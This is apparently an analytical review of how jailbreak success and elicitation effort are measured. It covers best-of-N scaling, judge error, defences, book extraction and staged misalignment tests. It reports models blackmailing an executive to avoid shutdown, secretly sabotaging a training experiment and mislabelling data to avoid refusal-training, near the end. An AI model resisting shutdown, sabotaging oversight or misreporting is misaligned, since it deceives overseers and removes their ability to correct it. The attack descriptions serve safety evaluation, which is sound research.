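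One of their test models was OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, released in 2025. Random spelling changes succeeded on 93% of the HarmBench requests within 1,000 attempts, according to one of their two judges. The Beta method had predicted 89% and the simpler method 77%. Another attack did better on the first attempt, but the random changes overtook it by attempt 15. Even the ranking of two attacks can therefore depend on how many attempts the tester allows.

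Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that the shape of the curve depends on how strong the attack is compared with the model's safety training. When they sent plain requests, the failure rate followed a power law. When they added text designed to overcome refusals, an exponential factor could appear:

failure rate ≈ C N^(−ν) e^(−μN)

The value of μ depends on the hardest requests. If some requests have success probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, μ is 0 and the power law remains. If the added text gives every request at least a 1% chance of success, each attempt removes at least 1% of the remaining failures, so the number of failures eventually falls faster than any power law. Halder and colleagues saw this exponential fall on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, while a stronger model they call GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to a power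 law under attack.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) rejects the fixed power law and offers a different explanation for the exponential fall. Biroli drew 10,000 augmentations for each of 400 harmful requests on two small Qwen models. The exponent would stay constant under a true power law, but it kept rising, from 0.33 at around 30 attempts to 0.89 at around 3,000 on the larger model. Biroli's curve assumes that extremely hard requests are rarer than a Beta distribution implies. When the curve was fitted to the first 100 augmentations, its predictions of failure rates for larger attacks were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.6 and 1.9 for the Beta method on the two models.

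According to Biroli, the exponential fall may simply result from the test set's limited size. In the made-up set of five above, only the hardest request still contributes noticeably to the average failure rate after 100,000 attempts. The average then falls exponentially because the failure rate for a single request does. Biroli tested this idea on random subsets of the 400 requests and found that the exponential fall began after more attempts in larger subsets.

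That is good evidence for Biroli's explanation of Biroli's data, but the experiments used random noise rather than the specially designed text that Halder and colleagues added. Such text might really give every request a minimum chance of success. Adding more requests to the test set could help settle the matter. With a larger set, the exponential fall should start later if it comes from a shortage of requests, and at about the same point if the attack has created a minimum chance.

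*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compares four types of attack and proposes another curve, which rises quickly and then levels off as the attacker uses more computation. All these curves describe averages over a test set, so estimating the risk from one particular request still requires that request's own p.

### Splitting an attempt in two

Most of this work counts attempts without identifying what changed between them. Biroli separates the number of augmentations, N, from the number of completions, M, drawn from each augmented prompt. A new augmentation changes the prompt, while another completion of the same prompt changes only the sampling.

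The distinction can matter a great deal. For example, a request might have one augmentation in ten that produces a harmful answer half the time and nine that never do. The average chance per attempt is 5%. A hundred attempts with a new augmentation each time have an over 99% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. A hundred completions of one randomly chosen augmentation have only about a 10% chance, because nine times out of ten the chosen augmentation never works. If every augmentation had a 5% chance, the two methods would do equally well.

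Biroli's model borrows the idea of a barrier from physics. The chance that one completion is harmful is

p = e^(−α − η/T)

with a maximum of 1. The first part of the barrier, α, belongs to the request and stays the same whatever the augmentation or temperature. (It has nothing to do with the α in the Beta distribution.) The other part, η, depends on the augmentation, and raising the temperature T makes it easier to get over. For each request, η varies randomly from one augmentation to the next with an average of 1/β, so a high β means that the augmentation-dependent part is usually small.

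For a single request, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is then

1 − [average over augmentations of (1 − p)ᴹ]ᴺ

The expression in brackets is the chance that all M completions of one augmented prompt fail, and the attack fails only if that happens N times. Averaging the result over the requests gives the attack success rate.

Five numbers describe a model's behaviour on a whole set of requests. Biroli fitted them to two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The base version was trained only to continue text, while the instruct version was then trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

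| Fitted number | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Average α (the barrier that belongs to the request) | 0.56 | 2.14 |
| Spread of α across requests | 0.25 | 1.29 |
| Average log β (lower means a higher augmentation-dependent barrier) | 2.03 | −2.09 |
| Spread of log β across requests | 0.84 | 1.11 |
| Correlation between α and log β | −0.33 | −0.22 |

The further training raised both parts of the barrier. With both parts combined, a typical request's chance of getting an answer that the judge flagged was about 49% per attempt on the base version and about 1.2% on the instruct version, a 40-fold reduction. The two versions have the same architecture and Biroli applied the same strength of noise to both, so the difference comes from the weights. This is much clearer evidence about what a model contributes than a comparison of rival companies' products. The training also increased the spread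 of α, which suggests that it protected against some requests much better than others.

The fitted numbers also suggest that models differ in whether the prompt or sampling causes more of the variation between attempts, even under the same kind of attack. On Llama-3.1-8B, most of the barrier depends on the augmentation, so some altered prompts work far better than others. On Gemma-2-9B, most of it depends on the request, so augmentations have more similar chances of success and the outcome of an attempt depends more on sampling.

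Biroli found some evidence of these differences inside the models. A simple statistical predictor estimated the success rate from the smaller Qwen model's internal state after the model had read an augmented prompt but before it had written anything. On requests outside its training data, the predictor explained about 69% of the variation in the logarithm of the success rate between augmentations of the same request. Shifting the noise in the direction that the predictor associated with success raised the share of flagged answers from 5.6% to 16.4%, while shifts in random directions left it near 6%. Much of the apparent luck in the choice of augmentation therefore has a definite effect on the model before sampling begins.

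Temperature also had the predicted effect. When Biroli repeated the experiment at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5, the fitted barriers hardly changed, and only the augmentation-dependent part became easier to cross as the temperature rose.

The experiments used only English requests and models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In most of them, Biroli added noise directly to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which an ordinary chatbot user can't do. A check with random spelling changes supported the same general form but gave different fitted numbers. The five numbers describe a model's resistance to a particular kind of attack, and they would change if the attack or the judge changed.

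### Mistakes that repetition multiplies

The judge's mistakes are a bigger problem than they may seem, because the formula for repeated attempts applies to them too. Biroli's main judge flagged 4.4% of one model's completions as unsafe, while a second judge flagged 0.3% of the same completions. Biroli then labelled 500 completions by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts. Only 14% of the completions flagged by the main judge were harmful answers, compared with 79% of those flagged by the second judge.

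The mistakes matter most for the hardest requests, where there are few real successes to outnumber them. On the 20 hardest, the main judge wrongly flagged about 1.4% of completions as harmful. At that rate, a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail within 100 attempts about 76% of the time. With enough attempts, a tester using such a judge will record a success on almost any request. Biroli repeated the analysis with stricter labels and got a curve with the same general shape, which makes the argument against a fixed power law more convincing than the exact success rates.

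Nguyen and colleagues show that the measured success rate of resending a request can depend heavily on the judge. They sent 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to the old Llama 2-7B model 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8. A program that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes, though some of the answers were incoherent or irrelevant. A language model that also rated how specific and convincing the answers were counted 25. When they sent each request only once, the success rate was 0% under both judges, so even by the stricter count, one refusal was poor evidence that the model would keep refusing.

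### Newer models and defences

Published best-of-N results for the strongest current models are scarce. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used other attacks and reported the share of all attempts that produced a jailbreak confirmed by four out of five judges. The strongest attack, which revises its prompts in response to the model's answers, succeeded on 5% to 9% of attempts, depending on the model. A single attempt at persuasion succeeded 0.42% of the time on Claude Fable 5, 3.00% on Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on Claude Fable 5.1, so a later version of a model isn't always harder to jailbreak.

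These figures can't be converted into best-of-N success rates without knowing how the successes were spread across requests. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a smaller model, Gemma-2-9B, on which random spelling changes succeeded in 4.28% of individual attempts. If every request had the same chance, 100 attempts would succeed at least once on nearly 99% of requests, but the measured figure was 62%.

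Defences can greatly reduce the success rate of repeated attempts. With 100 attempts per request, random spelling changes succeeded on 89%, 92% and 62% of requests on three open models with no added protection. Zhang and colleagues then added SAGE, a defence that prompts the model to assess each request before answering, and the rates fell to 3%, 0% and 0%. But another attack, which sent one fixed prompt 100 times for each request, still succeeded against SAGE on 67%, 22% and 15% of requests.

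SAGE seems vulnerable to repeated attempts because it relies on the same sampled text for both the safety decision and the answer. Each new attempt therefore samples a new safety decision, and an attacker needs only one to be favourable. When Zhang and colleagues turned off the model's sampling, the attack's success rate fell by a far larger proportion against SAGE than against unprotected models. A defence whose decision came from a separate model at temperature 0 didn't show the same consistent effect. This weakness may not show in the average block rate. In one test on Gemma-2-9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and a separate classifier 95.6%, yet after 100 attempts per request the attack had succeeded on 12 of 100 requests against SAGE and 10 of 100 against the classifier.

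### Whose random numbers?

Repeated attempts help an attacker only if something differs between them. Zhang and colleagues discovered this through a mistake in an early version of their experiment, in which they sent a fixed prompt 100 times at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. The model generated all 100 answers, but they differed only because of batching on the server, so the researchers had in effect made one attempt and copied it. They fixed this by setting the temperature to 1. Randomly changing the prompt would also have made the attempts different.

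Suppose two attackers each have an average chance of 1 in 1,000 of getting a harmful output per attempt. One resends an identical prompt at temperature 1. The other sends randomly altered prompts at temperature 0 to a server with repeatable arithmetic, where one altered prompt in 1,000 always works and the rest never do. Both attackers have a 63% chance of success within 1,000 attempts. But if an investigator resends each successful prompt with new sampling randomness, the first attacker's prompt will work about once in 1,000 tries and the second attacker's will work every time. The investigator would attribute the first success almost entirely to sampling luck and the second entirely to the prompt.

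Hughes and colleagues measured resend rates of 15% to 46% at temperature 1, which fall between these extremes. Success in their experiment depended partly on which altered prompt the attacker happened to send and partly on which words the model happened to sample.

The attacker's alterations also come from a seeded pseudo-random generator, but that generator runs on the attacker's computer. If a provider turned off sampling, its own seed would no longer affect the output, but the attacker could still alter the prompt at random until something worked. The share of an output that is due to "the seed" therefore depends on which seed one means, and on whether a random change to the prompt counts as part of the prompt or as luck.

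## How elicitation effort is measured

Elicitation effort is whatever someone puts into obtaining an output. A harmful answer that takes 10,000 attempts to obtain is weaker evidence of what ordinary users will see than one that appears on the first attempt, and whoever obtained it was probably seeking it. Researchers measure effort in attempts, working hours, money, computation or information, and different measures can lead to different conclusions about which model was harder to break.

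### Attempts

If each attempt with a fixed prompt has a chance p of success, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. On the plain request, the harmful answer takes an average of 10,000 attempts from the hypothetical Model A and a million from Model B. On the pressured request, it takes an average of 5 attempts from Model A and 500 from Model B.

Averaging this number over a test set works badly because the hardest requests dominate the average. In the made-up set of five requests, with chances of success ranging from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000, the average is about 22,000 attempts, although three of the five need 1,000 or fewer. If even one request can never succeed, the average is infinite. The share of requests that succeed within N attempts avoids this problem.

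A tester can estimate that share for many values of N from one batch of answers. Suppose the tester has M answers to a request and k of them are harmful. Zhang and colleagues calculate the chance that N of those answers, picked at random, include at least one harmful one:

1 − C(M − k, N) ÷ C(M, N)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 2 harmful answers among 100, a random sample of ten would include at least one about 19% of the time. If the tester goes through all 100 in random order, the first harmful answer comes at position (M + 1)/(k + 1) on average, or about 34. This average makes the attack look too easy for hard requests. With 100 answers it can't exceed 50.5, its value when only one answer is harmful, and requests with no harmful answers are left out of the calculation.

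Two attacks can have similar success rates within a fixed number of attempts but differ widely in how many attempts they need for a first success. On unprotected Llama and Qwen models, Zhang and colleagues' fixed-prompt attack succeeded on 95% and 96% of requests within 100 attempts, and random spelling changes succeeded on 89% and 92%. The fixed prompt typically needed fewer than two attempts for its first success, while the spelling changes needed between 11 and 25, depending on the model.

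Neither statistic means much unless the attempts differ from one another, which Zhang and colleagues learned when they accidentally copied one attempt 100 times. They now recommend counting the distinct answers to each request and dividing by N. After they fixed the mistake, the typical result was between 0.97 and 1.00. A low result suggests an error but doesn't prove one, since a filter that blocks every attempt may return the same refusal each time.

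The number of attempts also doesn't show how useful the resulting answers were to the attacker. Against the SAGE defence, the fixed-prompt attack's success rates of 67%, 22% and 15% fell to 24%, 8% and 1% when Zhang and colleagues counted only answers with operationally useful details.

### Attaching a probability

"Model A gives the harmful answer within 10,000 attempts" is an incomplete statement, because it will do so only about 63% of the time. Hayes and colleagues proposed a fix in 2025 for research on memorised text, called probabilistic extraction. It states the number of attempts, n, together with the chance P that at least one of them produces the text. Rearranging the formula for repeated attempts gives the number required:

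n ≥ ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − p)

It takes 6,932 attempts at the plain request to have a 50% chance of getting at least one harmful output from Model A, and 29,956 to have a 95% chance. With the pressured request, it takes 4 and 14 attempts. If someone reports only "thousands of attempts" or "a few attempts", the reader can't tell which probability the count corresponds to or whether the person was lucky.

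Companies that sell access to a chatbot often hide its token probabilities, so an outsider has to estimate p from repeated attempts. The result also depends on how exact a match must be. Llama 3.1 70B would almost certainly reproduce 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word within 100,000 attempts, but Cooper and colleagues put the share at 18.7% when they allowed up to five token edits per 50-token passage.

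### Expert hours

The number of attempts is a poor measure of effort when a skilled person spends a day studying a model and then sends one prompt that works. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, therefore measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of malicious requests.

In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system's protections against biological misuse and over 7 hours to break the later one's, a roughly 40-fold increase. The two attacks worked about equally well.

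The same model's resistance to attack can also vary by subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on AISI's testing, put the effort at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Systems with public weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much work companies put into their defences. Across models, it found almost no relationship between general capability and resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 is a perfect relationship).

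Hours reflect skill and ingenuity, which a count of attempts misses. But they depend on who is doing the work, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts did. They are also noisy, because finding a jailbreak involves luck and one search of each system is a small sample. If search times vary as much as the number of attempts in best-of-N (an exponential distribution), the times for two equally strong systems would differ by a factor of 40 or more about one time in 20. A better reason to believe the difference in AISI's comparison was real is that the expert broke the first system with a publicly known vulnerability but had to develop a new attack for the second.

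Automation makes hours harder to interpret as a measure of effort. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool can use computation to do work that would have taken an expert hours.

### Money and computation

Measuring effort in money puts different kinds of effort on one scale. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak on current models. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of test requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on each model, then 500 chosen by experts.

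| | Random combinations that worked (of 1,000) | Expert-chosen combinations that worked (of 500) | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | lower bound only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | lower bound only |

Expert guidance raised the share of combinations that worked from 6.3% to 77% on Grok and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini. An attacker who knows more can therefore spend less, so a dollar figure means little without a description of what the attacker already knew. These figures assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, and they exclude the cost of building those tools.

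Timm and colleagues point out that dividing total spending by the number of jailbreaks found can give a misleading measure of cost, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak and many of the successes may be small variations on a single attack. They compare the attacker's task to searching a haystack, where many scattered needles are easier to find than one slightly larger needle. Their estimate corrects for the overlap between similar jailbreaks.

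For the two models with no successes, the effort needed could be any amount above the lower bound, or infinite. By the 3/K rule, 1,000 failures show only that fewer than about 0.3% of such random combinations work. The study also excluded attacks that adapt to a model's responses, so a model that withstood every combination may still be vulnerable to a stronger method. AISI reported in 2025 that its experts, who were not limited in this way, had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

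Measuring effort in computation avoids the problem of changing prices, but the result also depends heavily on the attacker's or tester's tools. AISI compared two versions of a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions. With the optimised scaffold, the model needed about 13% as many tokens to solve 25% of a set of cybersecurity tasks as it did with the unoptimised one. AISI had spent two weeks of concentrated experiments improving the scaffold. Counting only tokens would leave out this work, which made the reduction possible.

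### Information

All the measures so far describe what the attacker spent. Information theory offers a way to describe what the effort achieved. The cost of an output, in bits, is

−log₂(p)

where p is its elicitation probability. An answer with a probability of one half costs one bit, an answer with a probability of one quarter costs two, and each further halving adds another. The two hypothetical models then look like this:

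| | Plain request | Pressured request |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 13.3 bits | 2.3 bits |
| Model B | 19.9 bits | 9.0 bits |

Switching from the plain request to the pressured one lowers the elicitation effort by 11.0 bits for both models, so in this sense the prompt accounts for 11.0 of Model A's original 13.3 bits. The gap between the models is 6.6 bits under either prompt. (Both differences are calculated from unrounded figures.) They are the logarithms of the earlier ratios, 2,000 between the prompts and 100 between the models, so they can be added where the ratios had to be multiplied.

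The bits add up neatly in the example only because the pressured prompt happens to help both models equally. Real prompts often work on one model and fail on another, so the number of bits a prompt supplies depends on the model.

Measuring effort in bits also doesn't show whether a prompt persuaded the model to give an answer it had already learned or contained the answer itself. A request to correct the spelling of pasted instructions may reduce the bits still needed to nearly zero, so the prompt has supplied nearly all of Model A's 13.3 bits. A persuasive prompt that contains no facts about the weapon could have the same effect on the probability. To separate the two cases, a researcher would need something like a matched comparison with content the model couldn't have learned.

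The figures also depend on which outputs count. A particular 50-token passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ corresponds to about 70 bits, but a user who wants dangerous advice usually doesn't care about the exact wording. For that user, the relevant p is the total probability of all the harmful answers that would serve their purpose, which may be far higher.

Bits can also describe what an attacker gains by making N attempts and choosing one. Imagine ranking all possible answers from least to most useful to the attacker, and let u be the total probability of the answers ranked below a given one. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N answers, its probability density is Nuᴺ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. The average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities is

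∫ Nuᴺ⁻¹ ln(Nuᴺ⁻¹) du = ln N − (N − 1)/N

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The result is in nats, which use natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Ties in the ranking can only lower it, so the formula is an upper limit on how far selection shifts the answers on average. For 100 attempts the limit is 3.6 nats, or 5.2 bits. For 10,000 it is 8.2 nats, or 11.8 bits.

A particular answer can gain slightly more than this average. The chance of seeing it at least once in N attempts is at most N times its chance in one, so 10,000 attempts can gain at most log₂(10,000), or 13.3 bits. With the plain request, 10,000 attempts raise the probability of getting the harmful answer from Model A from 1 in 10,000 to 63%, a gain of 12.6 bits. Under either calculation, doubling the number of attempts adds at most about one bit. An attacker who only repeats the plain request would need at least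 2,000 attempts to match the pressured prompt's chance of success in one attempt.

### Prompt length

It might seem simpler to count the words the user typed. Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind in 2024, the adversarial compression ratio. A program searches for a short prompt, which may be gibberish, that makes the model produce a chosen text. The ratio is then

tokens in the text ÷ tokens in the prompt

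and a ratio above 1 counts as evidence that the model memorised the text. The reasoning resembles file compression. If a short prompt is enough to produce a longer text, the rest must have come from the model.

Cooper and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, with a line widely attributed to the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky: "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." The search found a 14-token prompt for the 17-token line, a ratio of 1.21. They then tried a remark the model could not have seen in training, made by Jalen Brunson during the 2026 NBA Finals. The search found a 22-token prompt for the 23-token remark, a ratio of 1.05, so the remark still passed the test for memorisation.

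The counterexample is weaker because Cooper and colleagues relaxed the definition of success. Schwarzschild and colleagues require the model to produce the text exactly at temperature 0, but their published code used a slightly different check. In 11 of Cooper and colleagues' 16 runs, that check reported success for a prompt that did not produce the text. Cooper and colleagues instead required an average probability (a geometric mean) of at least 0.9 per token, which allows the whole 23-token remark to have a probability as low as 0.9²³, or about 9%. The Brunson remark therefore shows a problem with a modified test, but not necessarily with the original.

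In both versions, a prompt can give away part of the answer. The prompt for the Brunson remark does this by reusing several of the remark's main words. Cooper and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to the prompt's length for each reused word. For this remark, any total penalty above one token would bring the ratio below 1.

Even without reused words, tokens are a poor unit of effort because they carry different amounts of information. A token chosen freely from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry up to 15.6 bits, so a 22-token string of gibberish can carry over 300. A language model can usually encode an ordinary English sentence of similar length in far fewer bits, because each word helps to predict the next. A search program can use this difference to fit much of the sentence into a prompt shorter than the sentence itself. Length is also a poor measure of persuasion, since a short prompt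 may remove a refusal entirely while a long, rambling one has no effect.

### One book and four models

*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) shows how far the measures can diverge on real chatbots. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover whole copyrighted books from four commercial models, all since overtaken by newer ones.

The researchers gave each model a short opening from a book and asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did so when asked directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not, so the researchers used best-of-N on them, with random changes to the instruction and a limit of 10,000 attempts. Once a model had continued the opening closely enough, they kept asking for more until it refused, reached the end or used up a fixed number of requests. They counted only nearly word-for-word passages of at least 100 words.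 The results for the first Harry Potter book were as follows:

| | Best-of-N attempts | Requests to continue | Cost of continuing | Share of book recovered | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | $119.97 | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 | 4.0% | 821 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 171 | $2.44 | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 52 | $8.16 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |

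GPT-4.1 took the most attempts to start, 20 times as many as Claude. Its resistance also made it the cheapest of the four models in total, because it refused to continue after the first chapter. The cost per percentage point of the book recovered was about 3 cents for Gemini, 12 cents for Grok, 34 cents for GPT-4.1 and $1.25 for Claude. By that measure Claude was the most resistant model, although it reproduced nearly the entire book. Its cost was high because the researchers used long conversations with many short requests, so the figure partly reflects Anthropic's prices.

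Ahmed and colleagues decline to rank the models, and their reasons apply to most comparisons of effort. They adjusted the settings separately for each model and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text, so the table leaves out the effort of finding good settings. On Gemini, the amount recovered varied widely with two settings that discourage repetition. GPT-4.1 refused inconsistently, and a more intensive search that restarted at each chapter recovered more text than the main experiment. The 4.0% is the result of one procedure and is weak evidence of how much of the book GPT-4.1 had memorised.

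The first Harry Potter book was also unusual, since most runs on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models continued its opening successfully.

The number of attempts varied greatly between books. *A Game of Thrones* took 6 attempts on Claude and 7,842 on GPT-4.1, while *The Hobbit* took 23 on Claude and 24 on GPT-4.1. Of the 12 books for which the study lists results, six took exactly 6 attempts on Claude and three more took exactly 23. Independent random searches would hardly ever match so often, so most likely every search went through the same sequence of random changes. The researchers altered only the instruction, which was the same for every book, so the sixth altered instruction may have worked on six books.

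If that is right, the six counts are closer to one measurement than to six. They also overstate the effort for anyone who already knows which instruction works, since that person could skip the five failures and start with the sixth version on each new book.

### Effort for the next person

All these measures describe the first successful attacker's effort, and people who copy the method may need almost none. In AISI's comparison, for example, the expert needed just 10 minutes because someone else had already found the vulnerability and made it public. AISI's figure doesn't include that person's time. Davies describes a universal jailbreak as "like a recipe", in contrast to a single toxic reply. If the 7-hour attack on the second system leaked and 1,000 people used it, the discovery time would average about 25 seconds per user.

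Copying a successful prompt doesn't always work well. In the best-of-N experiment, a prompt that had succeeded once usually failed when Hughes and colleagues sent it again, so someone copying it would often need several attempts, though far fewer than the thousands that some of the original searches took. Timm and colleagues expected prompts copied word for word from public sources to work poorly, because providers quickly block attacks that circulate widely, so they mostly adapted the underlying ideas, which takes some skill.

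A provider can block a copied attack only if it runs the model itself. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run the same version on their own computers indefinitely, so an attack that took weeks to find will keep working for anyone who has the instructions.

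## Misbehaviour provoked in staged tests

Safety testers also put pressure on models, often by inventing a scenario in which misbehaving would help the model reach a goal. Nobody in the scenario asks for the harmful act, so this isn't a jailbreak. But the tester writes the scenario, decides what the model can do in it, and may revise it until the model misbehaves. People therefore disagree about how much such a result shows about the model's disposition, meaning its pattern of behaviour across prompts.

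### The blackmail experiment

The best-known example is Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025. Researchers gave 16 models from several companies the role of Alex, an AI system that monitors email at a fictional firm. The emails given to each model showed that the firm would shut Alex down and replace it that day, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Alex could send emails without anyone's approval, and no instruction mentioned blackmail.

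The researchers varied two possible motives, the threat of replacement and a conflict of goals. In the goal conflict, the operator instructed the model to serve American interests, while the firm's new leaders were adopting a global outlook. The table shows how often some of the models blackmailed the executive, out of 100 runs in each condition.

| | Threat and goal conflict | Threat only | Neither |
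|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage, among other prohibitions, lowered Claude Opus 4's rate from 96% to 37%.

### The objection

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI (2025) compare research of this kind to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those projects seemed to succeed until the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues worry that testers who write elaborate scenarios are prompting models in a similar way.

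Their case against the blackmail result starts from the premise that the scenario left the model few other options, which Anthropic accepts. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the chief executive was unreachable. The researchers wanted any misbehaviour to take the form of a single act that they could count. They also repeatedly revised the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 more likely to misbehave.

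The next premise is that the model may have treated the scenario as fiction. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to violence. Anthropic partly concedes this point too, since mentioning an affair in the story prompts the model to use it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) go further and conclude that Claude 4 models treated such prompts as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters tend to act in those stories. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

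According to this argument, if both premises hold, the 96% figure mostly measures how well the testers wrote the scenario and is weak evidence of how often the model would blackmail anyone in other situations.

### How well the objection holds up

The 96% blackmail rate doesn't predict behaviour in ordinary offices, and Anthropic doesn't present it as doing so. But the tester's effort can't fully explain the rate, because the same scenario produced rates from 0% to 96% in different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash also blackmailed 96% of the time, although the researchers didn't tune the prompts on it. The rates for the two Claude models partly reflect a search for prompts that worked on them, a problem that doesn't affect the other models' rates.

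The control condition shows that the models weren't simply blackmailing anyone whose secrets they found, although 100 runs per model without blackmail can only rule out rates above about 3%. It doesn't fully answer Summerfield and colleagues' objection, because it removes the motive for blackmail rather than adding an honest way out. Anthropic says that models generally preferred ethical options when they had them, so blackmail rates would probably be lower in a less restrictive scenario.

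The evidence on fiction is mixed. In another version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment before acting. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. This is some evidence against the idea that the model misbehaves because it thinks nothing is at stake. However, a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour, and the runs in which it voices suspicion may differ from the rest in other ways. Asking the question also seems to have greatly reduced blackmail. The overall rate was at least 86% without the question and at most 30% with it, even assuming that the model blackmailed in every run where it reached no conclusion.

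*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. Some of the model's good behaviour in the test therefore seems to depend on recognising that it is being tested.

I also think the result can still matter if the model was playing a part, because a model with access to a real email account can send the threats it writes. Operators often give the model a different name in their products, so one that behaves worse as Alex than as Claude could cause them trouble.

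### What later models did

heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has received a perfect score on this test, meaning that none resorted to blackmail. A perfect score is weaker evidence if the developer has trained the model on similar scenarios, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues say that in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. They got better results on a broader set of tests by training an experimental model to advise users about ethical dilemmas, even though the model faced no dilemma itself in those conversations.

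Other tests of recent models have given very different results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, chances to sabotage safety research. A program flagged some runs as sabotage, but people who read a sample of them found only false alarms. Lynch and colleagues, who were looking for failures, had 12 newer models work on a training experiment that the model in the scenario had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one. The other ten models never did, though most sometimes blocked or changed the experiment and told the team. The researchers had developed the scenario largely on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so they warn against using the results to rank models.

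Another of their experiments measures how much closing off the alternatives contributes to misbehaviour. They asked models to label conversations in which an AI had refused an instruction, so the correct label was "non-compliant". They warned in the prompt that conversations with this label would be used to train future models not to refuse. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 82.2%. When the researchers added an option to decline, the rates fell to 4.4% and 26.7%. Most of the misbehaviour therefore depended on having no option to decline, but a sizeable part of Sonnet 4.6's did not.

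They also reversed the warning, so that the wrong label was the one that would discourage refusals. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%, although the conversations and the correct answers were the same. This difference is much better evidence of a motive than a single alarming transcript. All the conversations involved refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, so the lower error rates of other companies' models here don't show that those models are more reliable judges.

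### When the tester is also a model

Automated audits add another source of pressure. One model, the auditor, tests another by playing the users and simulating the tools. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an auditor ran 16 scenarios of up to 60 turns and could rewind a conversation and try again. Each rewind gives the tested model another chance to misbehave, much like an extra jailbreak attempt. Souly and colleagues therefore give separate figures for the last branch of a conversation, any branch, and the average over branches.

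Souly and colleagues also found that their auditor made harmless tasks look sinister. It had been instructed to look for misalignment, and it sometimes turned a request to improve a model's mathematics into one to train models to do pupils' homework for them. The tested models sometimes refused. As a control, Souly's team removed the instruction in some runs, which is a good way to check for the kind of prompting that misled the ape researchers.

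### Measuring the response to pressure

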